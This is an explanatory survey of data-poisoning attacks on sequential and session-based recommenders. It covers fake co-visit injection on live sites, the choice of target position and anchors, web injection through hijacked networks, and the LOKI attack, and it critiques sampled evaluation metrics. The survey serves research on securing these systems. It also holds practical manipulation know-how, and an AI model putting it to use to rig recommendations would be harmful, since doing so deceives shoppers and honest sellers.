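# Poisoning sequential and session-based recommenders with fake interaction sequences

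## How next-item recommenders learn, and where an attacker can intervene

A recommender system chooses a few products, films or articles from a site's catalogue to show each visitor. A sequential recommender takes the list of items a user has clicked, bought or rated, oldest first, and predicts the next item. A session-based recommender does the same using only the current visit. Operators train both kinds of model on logs of past behaviour, and anyone with an account or a browser can add to those logs. In a data poisoning attack, someone inserts fake sequences of clicks or purchases into the log and waits for the operator to retrain the model. If the attack works, the retrained model recommends the attacker's chosen item, called the target item, to real customers.

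The usual motive is commercial. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* that a merchant can inflate an item's sales by getting it in front of enough users. Evidence from live sites is scarce, and almost all published results come from offline experiments. In these, researchers train a recommender on a public dataset, add fake sequences, train it again, and count how many users would be shown the target item.

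### Predicting the next purchase

Suppose a customer has bought a phone, a phone case, a charger and a pair of earphones, in that order. During training, the model receives the first three purchases and learns to predict the case from the phone, the charger from the phone and case, and the earphones from all three. At each position it scores every candidate item, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the item the customer actually bought next scores higher and other items score lower. Four purchases, real or fake, make three training examples. After training, the model takes the whole history as input and recommends the items with the highest scores. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) uses only the order of purchases, so its model treats a gap of a day and a gap of a year the same way.

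Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2015), in *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed that small retailers and most news sites do not track visitors over long periods, and that many customers come only once or twice anyway. They therefore treated each visit as a separate sequence with no user attached. Their shopping dataset held about 8 million sessions and 31.6 million clicks, or roughly four clicks a session, whereas users in MovieLens-1M, a standard set of film ratings, average more than 160 ratings each. To poison account histories, an attacker needs fake users with registered accounts and plausible pasts, but poisoning anonymous sessions takes only visits. Very long fake visits may be filtered out. Hidasi and colleagues deleted very long sessions from a second dataset, a video platform's log, because bots had probably produced them.

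### The models under attack

Five models are frequent targets in poisoning studies. Each represents an item by an embedding, a vector of numbers learned from the sequences in which the item appears, and condenses a user's history into a vector of the same general kind. The models differ mainly in how they condense the history.

GRU4Rec (Hidasi et al.) is a recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of the session, called the hidden state. After every click, it replaces this state with a weighted mix of the old state and a new one computed from the latest item. It resets the state to zero when the session ends.

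NARM keeps the recurrent network and adds attention, a mechanism that gives each earlier click its own weight. *Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a shopper who is comparing shirts and clicks on a pair of suit trousers by accident. A model that follows the clicks alone may start recommending trousers or shoes. Attention lets the model give the shirt clicks most of the weight when it summarizes the session.

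SASRec, from Kang and McAuley, replaces the recurrent network with the transformer, an attention-based architecture that first succeeded in machine translation. At each position it weighs all the earlier items but none of the later ones. Attention ignores order, so the model adds a learned vector for each position. It uses only the most recent items in a history, which in the original tests meant 200 on MovieLens-1M and 50 on the other datasets. Researchers still use SASRec. For example, *When Transformers Meet Recommenders* (2025) combines it with a fine-tuned language model.

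BERT4Rec (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is a transformer that uses context from both directions. It learns by predicting items hidden at random from a history. Given a five-item history, for example, training might mask the second and fourth items and require the model to predict them from the other three. To get a recommendation, the operator appends a mask to the end of the history, and the model predicts the item in that position. Because the model uses context from both directions, fake interactions placed after the target item, as well as before it, help the model associate the target with the items around it.

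CL4SRec, described in *Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2020), adds a contrastive objective to next-item prediction. It makes two altered copies of each user's history by cropping it, masking some items or reordering a stretch of it. Training then moves the vectors of the two copies closer together and away from the vectors of other users' histories.

How much these models gain from order depends on the data, and some popular datasets are poorly suited to measuring this. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) replaced the recurrent part of GRU4Rec with a layer that does no sequence modelling. The share of test cases with the right item in the top five fell by 14% on Rees46, a log of shopping sessions, but by less than 1% on Amazon Beauty, a collection of product reviews. The Amazon timestamps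 record only the day, and a third of the Beauty reviews share a date with another review by the same user, so their true order is unknown. Kang and McAuley found something similar in 2018, when SASRec did slightly better on Beauty without its position vectors. Attack papers use Amazon Beauty heavily, but a successful attack on that dataset is weak evidence that the attack exploits order.

### The attack as a two-level problem

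An attacker can intervene before or after training. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two cases. In profile pollution, the attacker adds items to a real user's history, for instance through malware on their computer, which changes the existing model's recommendations for that user only. In poisoning, the attacker adds fake users to the training data, which may change anyone's recommendations, but only after the operator retrains the model. Some poisoners want to make the recommendations worse in general, a goal that *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) associates with rival platforms. Individual sellers tend to want one item promoted or demoted. Research on sequential models concentrates on promotion.

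Let X stand for the real sequences, Z for the fake ones, and t for the target item. Let θ be the model's weights and L the loss that the operator minimises in training. The attacker's problem then has two levels:

θ(Z) = arg min over θ of L(θ; X ∪ Z)

best Z = arg max over Z of Σ E(t, x; θ(Z)), summed over all real histories x in X

In the first line, the operator retrains the model on real and fake data together, which yields new weights θ(Z). In the second line, the attacker chooses the fake data Z. E measures the exposure of the target t, for example 1 if t is among the top ten recommendations for history x and 0 otherwise. If t is an obscure brand of earphones, the attacker wants fake purchases that make the retrained model recommend those earphones to people who have just bought phones and chargers. The attacker controls only Z, so it can affect recommendations only through retraining.

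Solving this problem exactly is infeasible, partly because items are discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can follow the gradient by making a pixel slightly brighter, but an item can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another. There are also too many possible sequences to try them all. With the 3,416 films in MovieLens-1M, a single 200-item sequence can take more than 10⁷⁰⁶ forms.

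Each trial is also slow, because the attacker learns the value of a candidate Z only after a full retraining. Kang and McAuley needed about 350 seconds to train SASRec on MovieLens-1M with one consumer graphics card. At that speed, even an attacker who had all the data could test only about 250 candidates a day, and MovieLens-1M is a small dataset. On a live site, the operator decides when to retrain, and a failed attempt leaves suspicious accounts behind.

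Zhao and colleagues describe the joint choice of all the fake sequences as NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They also note that the attacker cannot see the lists shown to genuine users. Attackers therefore commonly build a surrogate model to stand in for the victim, either by training it on public histories or by copying the victim's answers (model extraction). They then choose fake sequences that maximise the surrogate's score for the target item. This score changes smoothly, whereas the number of lists containing the target changes only when the target crosses the cut-off. Sequences optimised for the surrogate may not work on the victim, and most attack papers are largely about testing whether they do.

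### What the attacker knows and can do

At one extreme, the attacker has the victim's weights and its entire training log. Hardly any outsider has both, so more recent work assumes the attacker lacks one or both. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, add such limits to the two-level formula as restrictions on the attacker's knowledge and on the fake data the attacker can inject. These restrictions vary widely between papers, as two attacks on sequential models show.

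| | Yue and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's weights | Hidden | Hidden |
| Victim's architecture | Known in the basic setting, unknown in a harder one | Unknown |
| Other users' histories | None, nor any figures on item popularity | Those that some users publish, such as product reviews |
| Victim's answers | The top 100 items for any history submitted | Recommendation lists in reply to queries |
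| Fake users | 1% of the number of real users | 1% of the number of real users |

Neither set of assumptions is simply weaker than the other. Yue and colleagues need no real data, but their attacker needs an interface that accepts arbitrary histories and returns a hundred ranked items each time. They also count each submitted sequence as one query, although they record a new list after every click in it, so a budget of 5,000 sequences at the 200-item length they use for MovieLens-1M produces about a million lists. Zhao and colleagues consider heavy querying a detection risk and rely on published reviews instead, which assumes that reviewers' public histories resemble other users' histories.

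The 1% figure counts fake users, who can each have far more interactions than real ones. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, it means 60 fake users on MovieLens-1M, 402 on Amazon Beauty and 3,345 on a dataset of Steam game reviews. Beauty has about 350,000 interactions, fewer than nine per user. If each of the 402 fake users filled all 50 positions the model considers, they would add about 20,000 interactions, nearly 6% of the real total. The size of an attack therefore depends on sequence length as well as the number of accounts, even where a paper states only the number of accounts.

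### Measuring success

Researchers report most results as HR@K and NDCG@K. HR@K, the hit rate, is the share of users whose top K recommendations include a given item. In accuracy tests, that item is the one each user actually chose next, normally the last in their history, which researchers hold back from training. In attack tests, it is the attacker's target item. Petrov and Macdonald (2022) prefer the name Recall@K in *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*. The two metrics are equal when each user has only one correct item. NDCG@K gives more credit for a higher rank. An item at rank r contributes 1/log₂(r + 1) if r is at most K, and nothing otherwise.

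If the target item ranks 1st, 3rd, 12th and 40th for four users, two of them have it in their top ten, so HR@10 is 2/4, or 0.5. The four ranks contribute 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 to NDCG@10, which averages 0.375. If the two top-ten ranks were 9 and 10 instead, HR@10 would still be 0.5, but NDCG@10 would drop to about 0.15.

Both measures depend on how many items are ranked. To save computation, Kang and McAuley followed earlier work and ranked each user's held-out item against 100 others drawn at random. Yue and colleagues did the same in their attack experiments. This makes the test far easier. A model that ranked items at random would reach an HR@10 of 10/101, or about 0.1, compared with about 0.0002 on the full Amazon Beauty catalogue of 54,542 items.

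If the target's true rank is r in a catalogue of N items, a randomly drawn competitor outranks it with probability (r − 1)/(N − 1). The number of sampled competitors that outrank the target therefore follows a binomial distribution, as *Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling* (2024) explains. Hidasi and Czapp calculate that an item ranked 1,490th out of 10,000 has a more than 90% chance of placing in the top 20 against 100 sampled items.

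Measuring HR@10 against a random sample of items can greatly exaggerate an attack's success. For example, fake sequences might lift a Beauty product from 30,000th place to 3,000th for every user. The product would still be in no user's top ten, so HR@10 over the whole catalogue would stay at zero. Against 100 random items, the same change would raise HR@10 from practically zero to about 0.95.

Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021), in *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, measured the gap on real models. They trained four recommenders and scored each one against the full catalogue, against 100 items drawn in proportion to popularity (the protocol of Sun and colleagues), and against 100 items drawn uniformly. These are their HR@10 values for accuracy on Amazon Beauty:

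| Model | Full catalogue | 100 items by popularity | 100 items drawn uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.036 | 0.241 | 0.420 |
| NARM | 0.033 | 0.243 | 0.417 |
| GRU (a relative of GRU4Rec) | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.349 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.027 | 0.281 | 0.425 |

SASRec's score rises almost twelvefold between the first column and the last, with no change to the model. The order of the models also changes, so no fixed conversion factor can correct the scores. BERT4Rec is worst on the full catalogue and best under both kinds of sampling. Statisticians have proposed corrections, but *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) reports that even the best estimator may not recover accurate top-K results. It also cites Walid Krichene and Steffen Rendle, who analysed the problem in 2020 and advised avoiding sampled measures where possible. Computing time is now a weaker reason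 to sample, as Hidasi and Czapp ranked 172,756 items for each of 887,369 test cases in under four minutes on one graphics card.

An attack that reaches an HR@10 of 0.4 among 100 sampled items may therefore be weaker than one that reaches 0.04 across a whole catalogue. Scores from different papers are comparable only when the protocol, dataset and choice of target items all match, which is rare in this literature.

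## From faked co-visits to faked sequences, 2017 to 2019

Many sites put a list headed "People who viewed this also viewed" next to each product or video. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) worked out how to get a chosen item into such lists using only scripted page visits, and they tried the method on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. These lists depend on how often people view two items together, regardless of order. Anyone poisoning a sequential model must also decide how to allocate a limited number of fake visits, and must get their order right as well.

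### Getting onto an "also viewed" list

A co-visit occurs when someone views two items in the same browser session. The site counts the co-visits between items i and j, written w_ij, and the total visits to each item, w_i and w_j. It then scores how similar the two items are:

s_ij = w_ij / f(w_i, w_j)

Dividing by f keeps popular items from filling every list. In YouTube's published formula, f is the product w_i · w_j, and in Amazon's it is the square root of that product. Because the division favours obscure items, YouTube excluded videos with fewer visits than a threshold.

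The attacker picks some anchor items, meaning items whose lists should include the target, and has a script view the target together with each anchor. Suppose item k holds the last place on the list of anchor j. Under YouTube's formula the anchor's own popularity cancels out, and the target t displaces k after m fake co-visits if

(w_jt + m) / (w_t + m) > w_jk / w_k

The m appears twice on the left because each fake co-visit is also a visit to the target. If video k has 5,000 views, 250 of them shared with the anchor, the right-hand side is 0.05. A target with 1,000 views, none of them shared, then needs 53 fake co-visits. The target also needs enough total visits to pass the popularity threshold.

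Each anchor j therefore has a price, m_j, and a value, p_j, which is the share of the site's visits that go to it. With a budget of M fake co-visits, the attacker solves

maximise Σ a_j p_j subject to Σ a_j m_j ≤ M

where a_j is 1 for the anchors the attacker chooses and 0 for the rest. With a yes-or-no choice for every anchor, this is a knapsack problem. Yang and colleagues treat it as a linear programme, which standard solvers handle quickly. The best anchors are often not the most popular ones, because the items already on a popular anchor's list tend to share many visits with it and are expensive to displace.

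An outsider can't see the co-visit counts. On a site that publishes view counts, as YouTube does, the attacker can calculate an upper limit on the number of fake co-visits needed to get the target into each list, then add them gradually and stop when the target appears. On a site that shows only the lists, the attacker first estimates popularity from clues such as the number of reviews. The attacker then halves the parameters of the estimate if the target appears sooner than expected, or doubles them if it fails to appear. In a simulation with 100,000 items, an attacker who saw only the lists gained almost a third as much exposure as one with full knowledge.

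### What happened on live sites

Yang and colleagues ran their live tests from a single server, hid its address with a commercial VPN that cost about $10 a month, and varied the timing of the visits to avoid an obvious pattern. They spent a week estimating the missing numbers and three weeks attacking. On YouTube they made about 2,400 fake co-visits every twelve hours, or roughly 100,000 in all, and let each video play for about three minutes so that the view would count. By the end, each of the 20 videos they promoted appeared, on average, on the lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had more than 600,000 views. They had chosen anchors with only 500 to 10,000 views each.

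The other sites were harder to attack. On eBay, the attack succeeded on a smaller fraction of the chosen anchors, which Yang and colleagues attributed to the hidden view counts. On Yelp, where each list has only three slots, the average target still appeared in the lists of more than 20 restaurants. On LinkedIn, a promoted person gained about 15 appearances. Amazon showed its view-based list only for products with fewer than about five recent purchases, so the attack worked only through those products' pages. Better-selling products had a "frequently bought together" list instead, and faking purchases costs real money.

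These are some of the strongest results in the literature, because the recommenders were real and the attackers had no inside access. But Yang and colleagues describe no control group, so some targets may have entered the recommendation lists by chance. This matters more for their demotion tests, where any target that dropped off a list counted as a success. The team also measured appearances in lists rather than clicks or sales. By 2017 Google had published a deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues thought it unclear whether their attack would work on it.

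The sites updated their lists within one or two days, so the attackers could see which anchors had worked and move their effort elsewhere, without waiting for retraining as they would with a neural recommender. Yang and colleagues also found in simulation that a simple defense, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000, reduced the attacker's gain by about 40%.

Co-visit fraud remained a concern for online shops. In *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe a "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, which uses fake clicks to tie a low-quality product to a popular one. They also test ways to detect it on real shopping data.

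### Random and popular companions

An attacker can use a simple rule instead of solving an optimisation problem. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) sets out two such rules for recommenders that learn from ratings. In a random attack, each fake user gives the target a high rating and rates other items at random. In a bandwagon attack, each fake user rates the target alongside bestsellers. Because a few items get most of the attention, these fake users share items with almost every real customer. Both rules carry over to click data, where the attacker mixes the target with random or popular items.

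Yang and colleagues found that choosing anchors at random or by popularity did substantially worse than their optimised attack, however much the attacker knew. Many randomly chosen anchors have few visitors, and popular anchors require many fake co-visits.

The rules also did badly against models that predict the next item. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, added fake users equal to 3% of the real ones on Amazon Beauty, each with 15 actions. Their method, which trains an attacker by trial and error, did more than eight times as well on average as the better of the two rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules, because success meant reaching 20 particular users and bestsellers are a poor way to do that. A seller who wants exposure to everyone would lose less by using the rules.

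Simple rules also leave a recognisable pattern. Wang and colleagues point out that defenders can detect attacks that follow a fixed rule once they work out the rule.

### What a model learns from order

*Session-based Recommender Systems*, a handbook chapter, contrasts the table of users and ratings used by traditional recommenders with the time-ordered sequence of interactions used by session-based ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that a user paired with an item makes one training example in the traditional setting, whereas a sequence of n items makes n − 1.

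Suppose a fake user views three ordinary items, a, b and c, and the target t. The attacker can put t last or first:

| Fake sequence | Training examples | Times t is the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| [a, b, c, t] | a → b; a, b → c; a, b, c → t | 1 |
| [t, a, b, c] | t → a; t, a → b; t, a, b → c | 0 |

On a site that counts co-visits, both sequences add one co-visit between t and each of the other three items. A next-item model such as GRU4Rec or SASRec learns from the first sequence to recommend t to people who have viewed a, b and c. It learns from the second what to recommend to people who have already viewed t, which doesn't help the seller of t. If training compares the correct next item with every other item in the catalogue, the second sequence even slightly lowers t's score.

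The rule has exceptions. SASRec uses the same vector for an item in the history and as a candidate for recommendation, so putting t first can still shift t's score indirectly. BERT4Rec may mask t in first place during training and predict it from a, b and c.

The target item, t, doesn't have to come last. In [a, t, b, c], the step from a to t creates a training example with t as the answer, and the sequence looks less obviously designed to promote t. A left-to-right model gets one such example each time t appears after the first position, so some later attacks alternate the target with other items to get many examples from a single fake user.

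### A strong link or a busy one

A simple model that only counts transitions can illustrate the effect of those examples. For the current item, it ranks other items by their share of the views that came next in past sessions. Suppose a shop has 1,000 users, ten of them fake, and each fake user goes from item a to the target t exactly once.

If real users have moved on from item a 40 times, adding ten fake steps from a to the target t brings the total to 50 and gives t a 20% share, probably enough for first or second place. If real users have moved on from a 400 times, the same ten fake steps give t a share of 10/410, or 2.4%. Spreading the fake steps over ten less active items, one each, gives t a share of 1/41 after each item if each has 40 real steps, which is also 2.4%.

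The quiet item has a stronger link to t than the busy item does, but far fewer people visit it. If the shop picked each recommendation at random, using the shares as probabilities, it would hardly matter which of the two items was linked to t. Forty visitors to the quiet item would see t about eight times, and 400 visitors to the busy one would see it about ten times.

Shops, however, show ranked lists with a cut-off. If the 400 real steps out of the busy item are spread over 100 products, with four steps each, then t ranks first with its ten steps, and all 400 visitors see it. If instead ten products have 20 steps each, t misses a top-ten list and nobody sees it. The attacker's best choice is therefore a busy item whose visitors go on to many different products. Yang and colleagues' attacker similarly looks for an anchor with plenty of traffic and a last-placed item that is easy to displace.

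This arithmetic is less exact for neural recommenders, which give similar vectors to items that appear in similar contexts. A fake step from one phone case to t may therefore also raise t for people looking at other phone cases. These models also take earlier items into account, so a long history can outweigh the latest click. An attacker may prefer that the target appear only after a particular item, as in the 2026 experiments with trigger items.

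### Evidence on position

If order matters this much, changing the end of a sequence should affect a model differently from changing the start. The most direct test comes from researchers who removed data instead of adding it. Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, deleted up to ten items from the beginning, middle or end of every user's training sequence. They then retrained the model and asked it to predict the same final item as before. With ten items gone, NDCG@20 changed as follows:

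| Items removed from | SASRec on MovieLens-1M | GRU4Rec on Foursquare New York |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | −0.07% | −0.94% |
| Middle | −0.73% | −0.44% |
| End | −56.0% | −7.39% |

The amount of missing data can't explain the MovieLens result, since every row has the same number of items removed, about 60,000 out of a million. Recall@20 fell by only 15.3% when the removed items came from the end, so the right film was usually still in the top 20, but much further down.

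The effect was far smaller on Foursquare, a dataset of check-ins at places in a city, including for SASRec. Betello and colleagues suggest that longer histories and a larger set of items made losing ten interactions less serious. They also note that Oh and colleagues found the opposite in 2022, with early changes to a sequence disturbing the recommendation lists more. Oh and colleagues had altered a single interaction in the whole dataset, whereas Betello and colleagues altered every user's sequence. An early item is part of the input for every later example from the same user, which may be why one early change can have such a wide effect.

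Trained models are similarly sensitive to recent items. In *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training* (2023), replacing the first or middle items of users' histories reduced accuracy by less than 3% on a video dataset, while replacing the last items reduced it more. This matters for profile pollution because items added to a real person's history land at the end.

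The attacker needs the target t to follow suitable items, but this can happen anywhere in a fake sequence. Fake users only supply training examples, and SASRec's training gives an example from the middle of a history the same weight as one from the end. The removal experiment showed that real users' latest items help to predict what those users do next. It doesn't support putting the target at the end of each fake sequence, because nobody needs to predict what a fake user does next.

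Position in the sequence matters for two practical reasons. First, SASRec uses only a window of recent items, so fake steps outside it may never reach the model. Second, experimenters usually hold back each real user's last item for testing. If they did the same with fake users, a target in last place would never enter the training data, and an effective attack would look useless.

Adding fake users is closer to real poisoning than removing items from real users' histories. *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Betello, 2024) added fake users equal to between 1% and 20% of a dataset's real users and had them pick items at random, by popularity or by unpopularity. The accuracy of SASRec and GRU4Rec stayed fairly steady, but real users' recommendation lists changed a good deal. On MovieLens-1M, the overlap between the old and new lists was only about 0.35, on a scale from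 0 (no items in common) to 1 (the same items).

Much of that change may be noise. In the 2023 study, retraining on unchanged data with a different random starting point gave an overlap of 0.57 for SASRec and 0.35 for GRU4Rec on the same dataset. The two studies used different software and training settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a changed list is poor evidence of an attack unless the experimenter also measures how much lists change when the model is retrained without one.

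The fake users in the 2024 study didn't push recommendations in any useful direction either. On MovieLens-100K, popular films made up 5.73% of recommendations before Betello added fake users who favoured popular films, and 5.68% after. Those users mostly repeated a pattern already in the log. Betello had no target item and didn't vary any item's position, so the study doesn't show how much a target's position in a fake sequence affects its promotion.

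### Accounts and anonymous visits

Where a site requires no account, an attacker needs only a script, some IP addresses and time to fake a sequence. Yang and colleagues found that eBay gave much more weight to co-visits from registered users, so they registered ten accounts by hand. LinkedIn required so much personal information that they used five real people's accounts instead. A site can therefore make an attack harder by discounting anonymous visits, but a shop whose customers rarely log in would discount most of its data.

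An anonymous visit is easy to fake but supplies few training examples. A four-click session, about the average in Hidasi and colleagues' shopping log, supplies three. An attacker would need 67 of these ordinary-looking sessions to match the 199 examples from one fake MovieLens user with 200 ratings.

Producing enough fake clicks may not be a serious obstacle. One per cent of the 8 million sessions in that log is 80,000, or about 320,000 clicks. At the rate Yang and colleagues managed on YouTube, where each co-visit meant opening two pages, one computer could produce that many clicks in about a month. Getting the site to accept them as real would be harder. The operator can check an account's age and history, but for an anonymous session it has little beyond the clicks, their timing and the address they came from.

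An attacker can also generate fake views through real visitors' browsers. In *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed how someone who controls a public Wi-Fi network, a router or a proxy server can insert a script into an unencrypted web page. The script opens items on another site, such as YouTube, without the visitor noticing. If the visitor is logged in there, YouTube records the views as theirs, so the attacker can use established accounts without registering any. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested the injection only on their own accounts and made the fake co-visits with automated scripts. They judged such manipulation "feasible and sometimes effective".

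Very few poisoning tests, if any, seem to use the standard session datasets, such as the online shopping logs Yoochoose (used by Hidasi and colleagues) and Diginetica. Attack papers mostly use film ratings and product reviews, where every sequence belongs to an account. Those results may not carry over to session data. A model given only three or four clicks must rely heavily on the latest one, which should make a single fake link more powerful, but each fake session also has room for fewer links. A fair test would also need to set the attacker's budget in sessions or clicks rather than as a share of users, such as 1%, because an anonymous log doesn't identify users.

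## Attackers trained against a simulated recommender, 2020

An attacker with a fixed number of fake users must choose each item in their sequences, but can't retrain the victim recommender to see which choices work. LOKI, an attack that Zhang and colleagues presented in 2020, simulates the victim with several stand-in recommenders on the attacker's own computer. It uses influence functions, a statistical method, to estimate how retraining on the fake sequences would change the stand-ins. A reinforcement learning agent uses these estimates to learn, by trial and error, which kinds of item to put in which order.

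### What the attacker has to know

LOKI's attacker knows every user's complete history, but not the victim model's architecture or weights, or when the operator retrains it. The attacker can observe a little feedback, such as how often a target item appears in recommendations, and can add a limited number of fake users, each with a limited number of actions. Zhang and colleagues expect the attacker to buy these accounts on the underground market.

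The attacker chooses a set of target items and a set of target users, and tries to raise the display rate, which is HR@K measured only on the target users.

Access to every history is by far the strongest of these assumptions. An outsider can collect public product reviews, but normally only the operator holds the log of clicks and purchases. LOKI relies on the full log to train the stand-ins, estimate how fake data affects them, and identify what the target users have already chosen.

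### Combining several recommenders

The stand-ins together form what Zhang and colleagues call the recommender simulator. Each one trains on the same log and ranks the catalogue for a user. With R recommenders, the simulator gives item i the score

score(i) = −(1/R) Σ w_r · rank_r(i), summed over the recommenders r

where rank_r(i) is the item's position in recommender r's list and w_r is the weight of that recommender. The minus sign gives items near the top of the lists the highest scores. Suppose two recommenders, each with a weight of 1, rank a hair oil 3rd and 9th and a face cream 1st and 40th. The hair oil scores −6 and the cream −20.5, so the simulator prefers the hair oil.

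The simulator is based on the idea that fake sequences designed for one recommender should also work on another that produces similar lists from the same data. Security researchers call this transferability. Ideally the attacker would adjust the weights until the simulator behaved like the victim, but Zhang and colleagues hand-set the weights that the attack uses in training. The attacker's limited view of the real victim therefore contributes little.

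### Estimating an effect without retraining

Retraining every stand-in after each trial would take too long, even on the attacker's own computer, so LOKI uses an influence function instead. This tool from robust statistics estimates how a model's weights would shift if one example counted slightly more in training.

Let z₁ to z_N be the training examples and θ̂ the weights that minimise the average loss on them, (1/N) Σ L(z_i; θ). Now add a fake example z with a small weight ε. At the old minimum the average loss had a gradient of zero, meaning that no small change to the weights would reduce it. The weights must now shift by some amount Δ until the gradient of the new total is zero again. For a small shift this means

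H Δ + ε ∇L(z; θ̂) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

Adding one example to N others is roughly the same as setting ε to 1/N. The attacker cares about the score f that the model gives target item t for user u, and this changes by approximately

−(1/N) · ∇f(u, t; θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z; θ̂)

The gradient of the loss on the fake example, ∇L(z; θ̂), points in the direction that would make the model fit that example worse, and the minus sign reverses it. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how strongly the real data constrain each weight. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shifts the weights more where the real data constrain them less. ∇f(u, t; θ̂) measures how the target's score for that user changes with each weight.

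The estimate can be close in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight is the mean of 100 numbers, which is 5, and someone adds the number 15. If the loss is half the squared distance, H is 1 and the gradient on the new number is 5 − 15 = −10. The formula gives a rise of 10/100, or 0.1, and the true rise is 10/101, or 0.099. If someone adds seven 15s instead, the estimates sum to 0.7 and the true rise is 0.65, so the error grows with the amount of fake data. It can grow faster in a real recommender, where the curvature changes as the weights move.

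For a recommender, H is very large. If each of 12,101 items had a vector of 50 numbers, the item vectors alone would contain about 605,000 weights, and H would have 366 billion entries, which would take almost 1.5 terabytes to store at four bytes an entry. Zhang and colleagues instead approximate H⁻¹∇L(z; θ̂) from a series of Hessian-vector products, which calculate the result of multiplying H by a vector without building H.

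### Choosing a sequence step by step

LOKI builds a fake sequence through reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually learns which ones lead to higher rewards. Zhang and colleagues model the task as a Markov decision process, a standard framework for making decisions in stages. The state is the sequence so far, and the action is what to add next. The reward is the estimated rise in the target items' scores for the target users, calculated by averaging the influence estimates across the stand-ins with the hand-set weights.

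This setup suits sequences because an item's value depends on the items around it. Adding a popular shampoo doesn't promote the target item by itself, but if the target users have bought that shampoo, adding the target item next becomes much more valuable. An agent that maximised only the immediate reward would never add the shampoo.

With 12,101 items and 15 steps there are about 10⁶¹ possible sequences, so the agent chooses among groups of items. One group contains all the target items and another contains every item the target users have already chosen. LOKI forms the rest by deriving a vector for each item from the interaction data and clustering items with similar vectors. Ten clusters would make twelve groups and cut the number of possible sequences to about 10¹⁶. At each step, the agent chooses a group and LOKI draws a random item from it. Zhang and colleagues argue that fake sequences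 don't need to follow an exact pattern, so learning about every item would be wasted effort.

The agent is a deep Q-network. For each state s and group a, it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect from choosing a now and choosing well afterwards. A GRU layer, the same kind of recurrent network as in GRU4Rec, condenses the groups chosen so far into a vector, and a further layer turns that vector into an estimated value for each group. In standard Q-learning, after receiving reward r and reaching the new state s′, training moves the estimate towards

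r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent usually picks the group with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, in case an untried choice is better. It stores each step in a memory and trains on samples from it, which lets it learn from the same trial more than once.

### The test on Amazon Beauty

Zhang and colleagues used a version of Amazon Beauty with 22,363 users, 12,101 items and 146,031 interactions, after removing users and items with fewer than five interactions. They promoted 20 target items to 20 target users and attacked two victim models, neither of which is a deep network. BPRMF compares a vector for each user with a vector for each item and ignores the order of interactions. FPMC adds a learned score for moving from one item to the next.

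The fake users numbered 0.5%, 1% or 3% of the real ones and took 5, 10 or 15 actions each. The largest setting had about 671 fake users and 10,000 fake actions, equal to nearly 7% of the real actions. LOKI achieved higher display rates than attacks using random or popular companions at every setting, and its rate rose with the number of actions. At the largest setting, it reached 0.055 on FPMC.

If that rate is an average over the target items, it corresponds to only about 22 of the 400 pairs of target user and target item, or roughly one target user per item. The maximum rate is 0.5, because a list of ten can hold only half of the 20 targets. LOKI still did far better than chance, since an item placed at random in a ranking of the whole catalogue would reach the top ten for 0.08% of users.

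LOKI's eightfold advantage over the better of the two simple rules may come mostly from knowing the target users' tastes. Its agent can draw directly on the items that the 20 target users have chosen. At the dataset's average of 6.5 interactions per user, these make up about 130 items, or 1% of the catalogue. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a rule that alternates these items with the target items without any learning, which would have been a fairer comparison than the random and popular rules.

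It is also unclear how well LOKI worked against an unfamiliar victim. Zhang and colleagues call their procedure a "leave-one-out strategy", which suggests that they removed the victim's type of model from the simulator, but they also describe the simulator as "the aggregation of all the methods". If the simulator included the victim's type, the attacker had an easier task than a real outsider would. If it didn't, an experiment with only these two models would leave just one in the simulator, so there would be nothing to aggregate.

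The improvement over the simple rules was larger on FPMC than on BPRMF. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models that can learn more complicated patterns give an attacker more to exploit. This is plausible because BPRMF ignores the item order that the agent chooses, but two victim models are weak evidence for a general rule. FPMC learns only transitions from one item to the next, so the experiment can't show whether planning over a longer stretch of the sequence helps.

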